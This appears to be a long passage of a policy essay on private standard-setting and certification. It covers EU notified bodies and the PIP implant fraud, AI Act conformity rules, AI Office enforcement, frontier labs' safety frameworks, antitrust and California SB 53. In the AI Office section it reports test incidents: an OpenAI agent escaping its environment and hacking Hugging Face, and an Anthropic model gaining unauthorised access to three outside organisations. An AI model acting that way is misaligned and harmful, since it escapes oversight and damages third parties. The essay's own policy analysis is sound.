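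The European Commission, the EU's executive, then asks one of the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, to turn the requirements into technical specifications. These are private bodies, and most of their committee members come from industry. The law on toys, for example, forbids small parts that could choke a toddler. A standard supplies the test: no loose part may fit entirely inside a cylinder of a specified size.

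The Commission checks the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard, and following it creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may use another method but must then prove that it satisfies the law, so most follow the standard. Goodman notes that the Commission often declines to cite standards, usually on the advice of private consultants.

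The next step is conformity assessment. For most low-risk products, the manufacturer does this itself and signs a declaration. Riskier products need a notified body, a private or public organisation that a member state has authorised to certify products under EU law. Depending on the product, the notified body may examine the design, test samples or audit the factory's quality system. The manufacturer can hire a notified body from any member state. After the assessment, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it throughout the EU.

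National market-surveillance authorities normally become involved only once a product is on sale. They can test products from shops, demand the manufacturer's documents, and order a correction or a recall. A member state that thinks a harmonised standard is too weak can also formally object, and the Commission can then withdraw the standard's citation from the Official Journal. Public inspection mostly catches what private checks have missed, so it depends on someone noticing that a product is dangerous.

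### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

PIP made breast implants in France. EU law required a notified body to certify them, and in 1997 PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to do this. TÜV examined the design documents and PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the approved design. It did not have to test the gel inside finished implants.

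The approved design used medical-grade silicone from an American supplier. From 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with a much cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. TÜV's auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police he had ordered his staff to hide evidence of the unapproved gel before the auditors arrived.

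The company's purchase records were harder to hide, but TÜV did not compare them with the company's output. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year and each contains 300 millilitres of gel, so it needs 30,000 litres. If its invoices show only 5,000 litres of the approved gel, five-sixths of the gel in its implants must be something else. An auditor could do this calculation in an afternoon without knowing anything about silicone.

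French surgeons began to report an unusual number of ruptures, and in March 2010 inspectors from the national agency for health products visited the factory. They found that most of the implants PIP had made since 2001 contained an unapproved gel. By the end of the month, the agency had suspended the sale and use of the implants, which some 30,000 women in France and several hundred thousand elsewhere had already received. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as others, but found no evidence of a long-term threat to health.

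Unlike TÜV, the French inspectors had reports from surgeons, legal powers and no contract with PIP to lose, but they were also late. American public inspectors had visited the same plant in 2000 and found serious manufacturing problems with PIP's saline implants. Their warning concerned a different product, but it was a reason to watch the company more closely. PIP went on selling implants in Europe for another decade.

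### The certifier's duties in court

A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013. PIP was bankrupt by then, and its insurance covered only operations in France, so many women sought compensation from TÜV instead. TÜV replied that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job had been to audit a quality system.

One of the women, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued in Germany for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of a notified body. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice answered that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules.

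This gave certifiers an incentive to examine little, since they were then unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige them to look further. The ruling was still a reasonable reading of the law at the time, which allowed but did not require notified bodies to make unannounced visits.

The Court of Justice also held that the certifier's role was meant to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when a careless certifier has to compensate them, and the results differed. Schmitt lost in Germany in June 2017, although the same German court accepted in 2020 that certifiers could in principle be liable to people harmed by a device. A Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. Certifiers thus risked liability, but the size of the risk depended on where a patient sued, and judgment came a decade or more after the mistake.

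### Tighter rules and a shortage of certifiers

The Commission responded in September 2013 by recommending that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years, test samples, and check that purchases of critical materials match the number of finished products. It also tightened the rules on how member states authorise and supervise these bodies.

A new Medical Device Regulation followed in 2017. It made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years, in addition to a yearly audit. As a general rule, no lead auditor may audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. National authorities must assess notified bodies together with experts from the Commission and other member states, which makes it harder for one lenient country to attract these bodies and their clients.

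The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body. The reforms adopted part of what worked in Gujarat (rechecks and closer supervision) but left out random assignment and central payment.

But when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had obtained authorisation under its stricter rules, and manufacturers warned that safe, established devices would disappear from hospitals while awaiting certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for many existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. Stricter checks are of little use without enough qualified people to carry them out, and the AI Act soon ran into a similar problem with its standards.

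### Which AI systems need an outside check

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats a high-risk AI system much as older laws treat a medical device. Its essential requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before putting such a system on the market, the company that developed it, called the provider, must show that the system meets these requirements, and it may rely on harmonised standards to do so.

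There are two routes into the high-risk category. One covers AI that forms part of an already regulated product. The other is a list of sensitive uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. The category determines who does the checking:

| High-risk system | Who assesses conformity | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | A notified body, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards and opts for self-assessment | 2 December 2027 |
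| Most other listed uses, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A public market-surveillance authority replaces the notified body when a biometric system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

Most providers of systems for the listed sensitive uses will therefore certify themselves, even though their systems can lead to someone being denied a job or a loan. The rule for biometric systems is stricter until the missing standards are published, because a provider of those systems can choose self-assessment only if it follows a standard. A company that sells CV-sorting software may assess itself with or without one.

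A provider that substantially modifies a system has to assess it again. This rule is hard to apply to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and may change their behaviour as they go. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the AI Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A certificate for such an agent would describe a system that no longer exists, much as TÜV's certificate described implants that PIP had mostly stopped making.

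### Standards that came late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the law was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

In early 2026 Nannini and colleagues counted seven main draft standards from the committees, covering quality management, risk management, logging and human oversight, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, data quality, and bias. Only the quality management draft had completed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a favourable vote at that stage, skipping a later round in which national members could still have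 objected. They aimed to finish by the last quarter of 2026.

The quality management standard was published in October 2026, while the others were still in development. Like the quality system that TÜV certified at PIP, it covers how a company organises its work, such as who is responsible for testing and how staff keep records. It does not specify how accurate an AI system has to be.

The EU had meanwhile postponed the duties, which were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved these dates back by 16 and 12 months respectively, partly because the standards were late. The European Parliament announced its approval in June 2026 in a press release, *AI Act* (2026), which described the measures as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock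 and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only gave the EU more time.

The AI Act also allows the Commission to write common specifications instead of relying on a harmonised standard. These are technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity. The Commission can write them if a standards organisation refuses a request, misses the deadline or delivers a standard that does not adequately protect fundamental rights, and if no suitable standard is likely to appear within a reasonable time. A committee of member states has to approve the specifications.

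The missed deadlines largely met those conditions. Postponement was still easier, because the Commission would have needed the same scarce experts to write its own rules, and companies would have had to switch from those rules to the standards when they arrived. The Commission's power to intervene may be more useful as a threat, as a similar power was with the American dresser standard.

### Who defines compliance in the meantime

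Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues that companies have taken over work that standards bodies have left undone. In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, published in Just Security, he describes a government agency that uses AI to screen benefit claims for fraud. No standard specifies an acceptable rate of false accusations or how carefully officials must review flagged cases, so the agency or its supplier writes internal documents that settle both questions. If the system later harms people, courts and regulators will consult those documents to decide whether it complied with the law, so the supplier will in effect have written the standard for judging its own system.

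The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud over childcare benefits. Parents with immigrant backgrounds suffered disproportionately. Cofone points out that no published standard for error rates or human review existed to force a correction before the harm grew.

He finds the same gap in the United States, where federal law forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified racial disparities but does not say which disparities are unjustified. Guidelines from 1978 addressed this for pencil-and-paper tests by stating how to compare pass rates and which differences were suspicious. No agency has done the same for AI hiring tools. In Canada, a proposed AI law died in 2025 after critics objected that they could not judge it because it left its most important definitions to later regulations.

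Cofone blames a shortage of money at standards bodies, companies' interest in loose rules, and above all the distance between lawyers and engineers. For example, the AI Act requires both accuracy and human oversight but gives no guidance for cases where people cannot effectively oversee the most accurate system. He proposes that lawyers and engineers draft such provisions together instead of taking turns.

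Cofone's argument applies less directly to the AI Act since the postponement. Until December 2027, a provider of CV-sorting software has no duty under the act to certify anything, so its documents have no official role yet. A court can also reject a company's definition of adequate testing, and Cofone accepts that providers run this risk. But habits formed before the deadline will be hard to change afterward, and a regulator with no benchmark of its own may struggle to explain why a company's is wrong.

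Even if the standards were finished, one objection would remain, which is that technical committees should not make some of these decisions at all. Goodman accepts that the European method has worked well for products such as toys and explosives, where the main danger is physical injury. AI systems also affect privacy, equality and other rights. A medical AI tool should work for patients of every background, and checking this may require sensitive data about them. How much privacy patients should give up for a more representative dataset is a political question, and a committee of mostly industry representatives has no mandate to answer it.

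Suppose an agency screens 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. With a low threshold for suspicion, its system catches 900 of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claimants, or 4,950 people. With a higher threshold, it catches 600 frauds and wrongly flags 1%, or 990 people. Engineers can establish these figures, but they have no special authority to decide whether catching 300 more frauds justifies flagging 3,960 more honest people.

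Defenders of the method reply that committees do not have to make that decision. Elected legislators fix the essential requirements, and the Commission's request is supposed to be precise enough to leave the committee no political choices. The Commission can refuse to cite an unsatisfactory standard, providers can comply in another way, and member states can object. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) confirms that the Commission has strong means of influencing standards bodies, but warns that using them could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation.

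This is a good defence of standards that specify how to measure something. A committee can define a false accusation, state how large a test sample has to be and require separate results for different groups without deciding what result is acceptable. It is a weaker defence of standards that set the acceptable rate. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the legislators have not chosen a rate for a committee to apply. If the EU wants a common limit, common specifications are a better instrument, because the Commission and the member states would have to defend the number in public.

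Goodman prefers to develop shared conventions in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Each member state should have at least one running by August 2027. Sandboxes would give regulators practical experience of hard cases. But if a regulator and a few companies work out a convention together, they could leave out the affected public, as a standards committee does.

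Outsiders also need to see the process to check where a committee has gone beyond measurement and made political choices. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

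### A separate route for general-purpose models

Product law normally regulates a product according to its intended use. A general-purpose AI model can write a poem, screen job applicants or look for flaws in a bank's software, so its developer cannot certify it for a single use. EU legislators added a separate chapter for these models while negotiating the AI Act. The chapter requires all developers to document their models and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models, which the act identifies mainly by their training compute, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure.

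No notified body checks these models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any harmonised standards for them. Companies can instead sign a code of practice, which independent experts drafted over several rounds of comments from AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The Commission published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Under that chapter, each company writes its own safety framework.

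A developer that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others have to show the Commission that they meet the law in some other way. But signing does not give a developer the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. The European Parliament's researchers stress this difference because the Commission describes the code as comparable to harmonised standards. The code's weaker status helps regulators because they can question a signatory's safety without first having to overcome a legal presumption.

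General-purpose models differ from high-risk systems mainly in how the rules are enforced. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly and has been able to use its full powers since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents and information, and if these are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer may have to provide access to the model, including its source code. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

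The Commission can also limit a model's availability. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, asked about the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Losing the European market would probably be a stronger penalty for a developer than a fine, as the production cap was for Boeing.

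A scientific panel of independent experts, whom the developers do not pay, gives the AI Office technical advice. The panel can send a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can respond by evaluating the model. The EU appointed 60 experts in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

The AI Office needs such help. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. That is fewer than the FAA had to oversee Boeing's delegates.

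### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, who represents AI developers before the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that its approach had been very cooperative until then. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could serve the same purpose as surgeons' reports in the PIP case.

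Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

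During tests that summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

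In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the law's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Written requests alone cannot verify these claims, because the companies supply the answers.

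People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced a fine, a recall or an evaluation of any model.

A formal case would have to settle whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiry as a test of whether the law applies to models that escape during testing. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that it does not cover the incidents. The Commission is reportedly considering the argument that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal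 research. The act's text gives this argument some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

If the lawyers are right, the AI Office can question a company about a model on sale but has little power over its experiments with the next one. This limit would suit toys and implants, which can hurt the public only after they leave the factory, but an AI agent with internet access can hurt the public while its developer is still testing it.

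## Safety thresholds that AI companies write and negotiate

An AI company's own safety framework can cover experiments that product law may not. OpenAI's, for example, requires safeguards while a highly dangerous model is still in development. But the company sets the thresholds in its framework, tests its own models against them and can change them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks since the start of 2025.

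### Three thresholds for one danger

All three companies have a threshold for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies it to models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies its threshold to models that provide "uplift in reference scenarios" to people with low to medium resources, if this adds expected harm on a severe scale.

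"Counterfactual assistance" and "uplift" both mean help beyond what a person could have found anyway, so these definitions need a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Anthropic states no baseline for this threshold, though for a second threshold, on novel weapons, it suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, small increases in help add up across releases. If a company compared each model only with the previous one, each release might add too little help to reach the threshold.

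The definitions also cover different people. A trained microbiologist who works alone with little money is not a novice, so a model that helps her might stay below OpenAI's High level. But she has few resources, so the same model could reach Google DeepMind's threshold.

The companies differ further in the evidence they require and in what happens next:

| | Evidence | Consequence | Who decides |
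|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests of its own choice, explained in a public Risk Report every three to six months | Keep or improve existing protections, such as filters for dangerous requests and defences against theft of the model | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Automated tests with preset warning scores, then expert studies if needed | Security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group |
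| Google DeepMind | "Early warning" tests, then a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable | No general release until the remaining risk is acceptable, plus a recommended level of security | An "appropriate governance function" |

OpenAI's preset scores come closest to a measurable limit, but its internal safety group can weigh any other evidence. An inspector with a ruler and a steelmaker's data could check a boiler against the engineers' formula, whereas applying any of these three thresholds requires a judgement that the company's own experts might dispute. Anthropic admits that it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment is. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework's latest version, welcomes several changes but finds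 that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### What OpenAI removed in 2025

Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework had a threshold for persuasion. At the highest level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category, reasoning that the framework should cover only severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also reasoned that many problems of persuasion needed a response from society as a whole. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI planned to rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring for misuse.

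The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". The company should still do its part, even though society may have to deal with much of the problem. The criticism seems right about the most extreme case, since a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could surely cause severe harm. OpenAI's rule that it tracks only risks it can measure is a better defence, because a test of mass persuasion is hard to design.

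After OpenAI removed manipulation from its own list of risks, a public authority in effect restored it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, has sections on harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The EU's code of practice names the same four risks.

OpenAI had previously said that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. The 2025 rewrite allows it to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and it remains more protective than the rival. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. Fortune described the change more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released something similar.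 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critique, says the document left it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

### Astra reaches the top level

Under the framework, if a model reached the Critical level, which is above High, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for such a model. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

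On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It had already stopped some training because its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and says the largest planned run was still on hold. It refers to the framework update as still to come.

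The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company expected those safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for safety documents that staff would have to complete before continuing a major training run.

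The threshold clearly had some effect. OpenAI delayed a valuable product and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. But the halt was partial, and smaller experiments continued under stricter controls. OpenAI also wrote the standard for ending the halt, and no outsider had the authority to object that the new safeguards fell short.

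### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy made a firmer commitment. The company would pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, withdrew that promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. The main reason in the policy is that one company cannot control the total risk. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

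The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risks and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither condition covers the race that Anthropic fears, in which at least one close competitor is careless. In that race, which may be the most dangerous case, Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider" a pause.

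The change has some merit. A promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody, and governments might wrongly rely on it. The new Risk Reports also give outsiders more to examine than the promise did. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that the public cannot judge the conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they publish their findings. The company still picks them, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the choice.

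Much therefore depends on how Anthropic defines "highly capable", a definition it adjusted in April and again in July 2026. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The July version clarifies that only the overall pace counts. For example, if progress has been ninefold a year and AI tools keep it from slowing to threefold, the threshold is not met, even though the tools account for much of the progress. By Anthropic's definition, a doubled pace would be about 81-fold a year. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is less alarming than a runaway one. This is defensible, but the wording also postpones the compulsory review, and Anthropic did not need a regulator's agreement to adopt it.

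### Who has a seat

If a company's caution depends on its rivals, common standards are an obvious remedy. Companies' standards have converged somewhat through imitation. OpenAI notes that its internal safety reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track.

The companies can negotiate in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members are all companies that build advanced models. They compare testing methods and publish the practices they agree on. Google DeepMind lists the forum's reports among the sources for its own framework. Governments and academics can offer advice but have no vote.

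Formal standards bodies involve a wider range of participants. Two international organisations, ISO and IEC, have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. A national standards body represents each member country, and companies, academics and officials take part through its delegation. A working group writes a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The committee has issued dozens of AI standards, mostly on terminology and management, according to *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025). The companies and their forum still mostly decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

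### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo, who study technology law at the University of Pennsylvania, still think private standards are the most promising way to govern AI, though they do not claim the method is ideal. They argue that no institution can be democratic, expert and fast at once, so the fair comparison is with regulation as governments actually practise it.

Mueller and Yoo argue that private committees offer expertise and speed, the usual arguments for industry rules, and can also work across borders. Because nobody has to adopt a private standard, competing standards must also win users on merit. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. A government standard binds everyone even if it is flawed. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip,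 an encryption device that would have given police access to private messages, and a researcher soon found serious security holes in it. Mueller and Yoo accept that companies can ignore voluntary standards or capture the committees that write them, but think careful design and government support can manage both problems.

Their point about expertise fits the history of the boiler code well. The argument from competition is harder to apply to AI safety. People who chose Wi-Fi got the faster connection themselves, but most victims of a biological attack would not be customers of the company whose model assisted it. Buyers therefore have little reason to reward the strictest threshold. Competition made New York's vehicle testers more lenient, and the frameworks of all three AI companies now allow for the possibility that a rival's weaker safeguards will affect their own.

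Institutions that work quickly also tend to involve fewer parties. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026, which it could do because few people had to agree. The European committees on AI standards, which include many more parties, missed their deadlines.

Other industries show when competitors can regulate themselves. American chemical manufacturers set up a programme called Responsible Care, which had codes of practice for handling hazardous chemicals. Its members varied greatly, and some could benefit from its reputation without changing much. Plants in the programme emitted 15.9% more toxic pollution than similar plants outside it. Nuclear power companies did better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they created after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. There were few of these companies and they were similar, so the leaders could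 put pressure on any that fell behind. A credible threat of public penalties and a regulator that can cover what self-regulation misses also seem to matter.

Frontier AI partly meets the first condition, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. But these companies differ more than they seem to, as their responses to the EU's code showed. They also compete for the same customers and can gain from a rival's delay, whereas American nuclear companies mostly served separate regions. This makes the threat of government regulation more important. The furniture industry's dresser standard became strict enough when a government rule was close, and OpenAI's section on manipulation appeared in a document written for regulators.

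### When competitors agree to slow down

American antitrust law limits what AI companies can agree to do together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of a technical standard, but they condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output almost automatically. A shared method for testing whether a model can help make a weapon is therefore fairly safe legally, while a joint promise to delay new models looks more like an agreement to restrict output.

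A safety motive is a poor defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, cheap work would endanger the public. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel*, the Court later held that a standards body could be liable for its volunteers' conduct. Congress reduced this risk in 2004 for standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but not for the companies that take part in them. A closed group of three AI developers would probably not qualify for the protection.

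In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. To win, the subscribers have to show an actual agreement, not just similar statements. But even a weak suit can make company lawyers wary of further safety meetings.

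Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks on safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both can be right, because they may have different kinds of work in mind. Companies can exchange test methods and incident reports under existing law, but an agreed pause would carry much more antitrust risk. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "collective action among frontier labs" to keep safety level with capabilities, combined with government measures to support monitoring and coordination.

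The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts and published their answers in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help in ordinary cases without letting a few dominant companies hold back products together. But it only indicates what the government intends to prosecute, so it would not have stopped the subscribers, who are private plaintiffs. If companies ever need to pause together, a law ordering the pause would be safer for them than an agreement among themselves, and elected officials would be accountable for it.

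### How California makes a promise binding

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, lets the state enforce safety thresholds that companies write themselves. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests against them and chooses safeguards. A company that breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case.

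The law also requires developers to disclose some evidence. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

These rules work best for promises that an outsider can check. The attorney general can easily see whether a company published a report on time, but would find it much harder to prove that the company's argument for a model's safety was not "strong", or that the remaining risk was not "acceptable". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, obtain fuller reports of serious incidents and prepare for AI that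 automates AI research. Several basic choices remain open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming reports. Experts in this field move between the organizations involved. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

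The state may also be unable to enforce a company's most ambitious promises. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document because the law and Anthropic's own policy define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI (2026) likewise says its Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also contains practices that go beyond the law. If only the compliance document counts as the legal framework, a company could break a stricter promise in its main policy without necessarily breaking SB 53.

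The law lets each company decide what its safety framework contains. It sets no level of capability at which a developer must stop, prescribes no test and does not require the state's approval before a release. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Developers have an incentive to make vague commitments, because they can be fined for breaking a promise to pause, but the attorney general has little to enforce if they promised only to consider pausing. Public comparison discourages vagueness, since a vague framework looks bad beside a precise one, but this pressure is weaker than the threat of a fine. The fine is also small compared with the EU's maximum, which rises with a developer's turnover.

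SB 53 does not require outside audits, though Illinois has since made them compulsory. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it would let four outside organisations examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from within, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Such access could reveal far more than a published framework does. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and California cannot make the company invite them back unless its SB 53 framework promises such access.

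## Licensed private verifiers for frontier AI in the United States

OpenAI could choose its own assessors in November because California's SB 53 lets companies do so. Newer American laws and bills would give government some control over the choice by licensing the private bodies that check AI developers, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The idea grew out of a plan to make companies buy regulation from competing private firms. Legislators have since changed most of that plan, and several of their laws do not require anyone to hire a verifier.

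### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) set out this plan for AI, building on work Hadfield published in 2017. Gillian Hadfield worked at the University of Toronto and OpenAI, and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They thought governments lacked the technical knowledge to turn public demands into good rules for AI. Industry standards bodies had more of that knowledge, but nobody had elected them to decide how much risk people should accept in return for AI's benefits.

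Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent payments that a bank's AI system may approve, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which writes the detailed rules, monitors its clients and penalises violations. The regulator might also build its own AI tools to sample a bank's transactions automatically. Hadfield and Clark expected competition to bring investment in such tools, which they thought governments were unlikely to develop.

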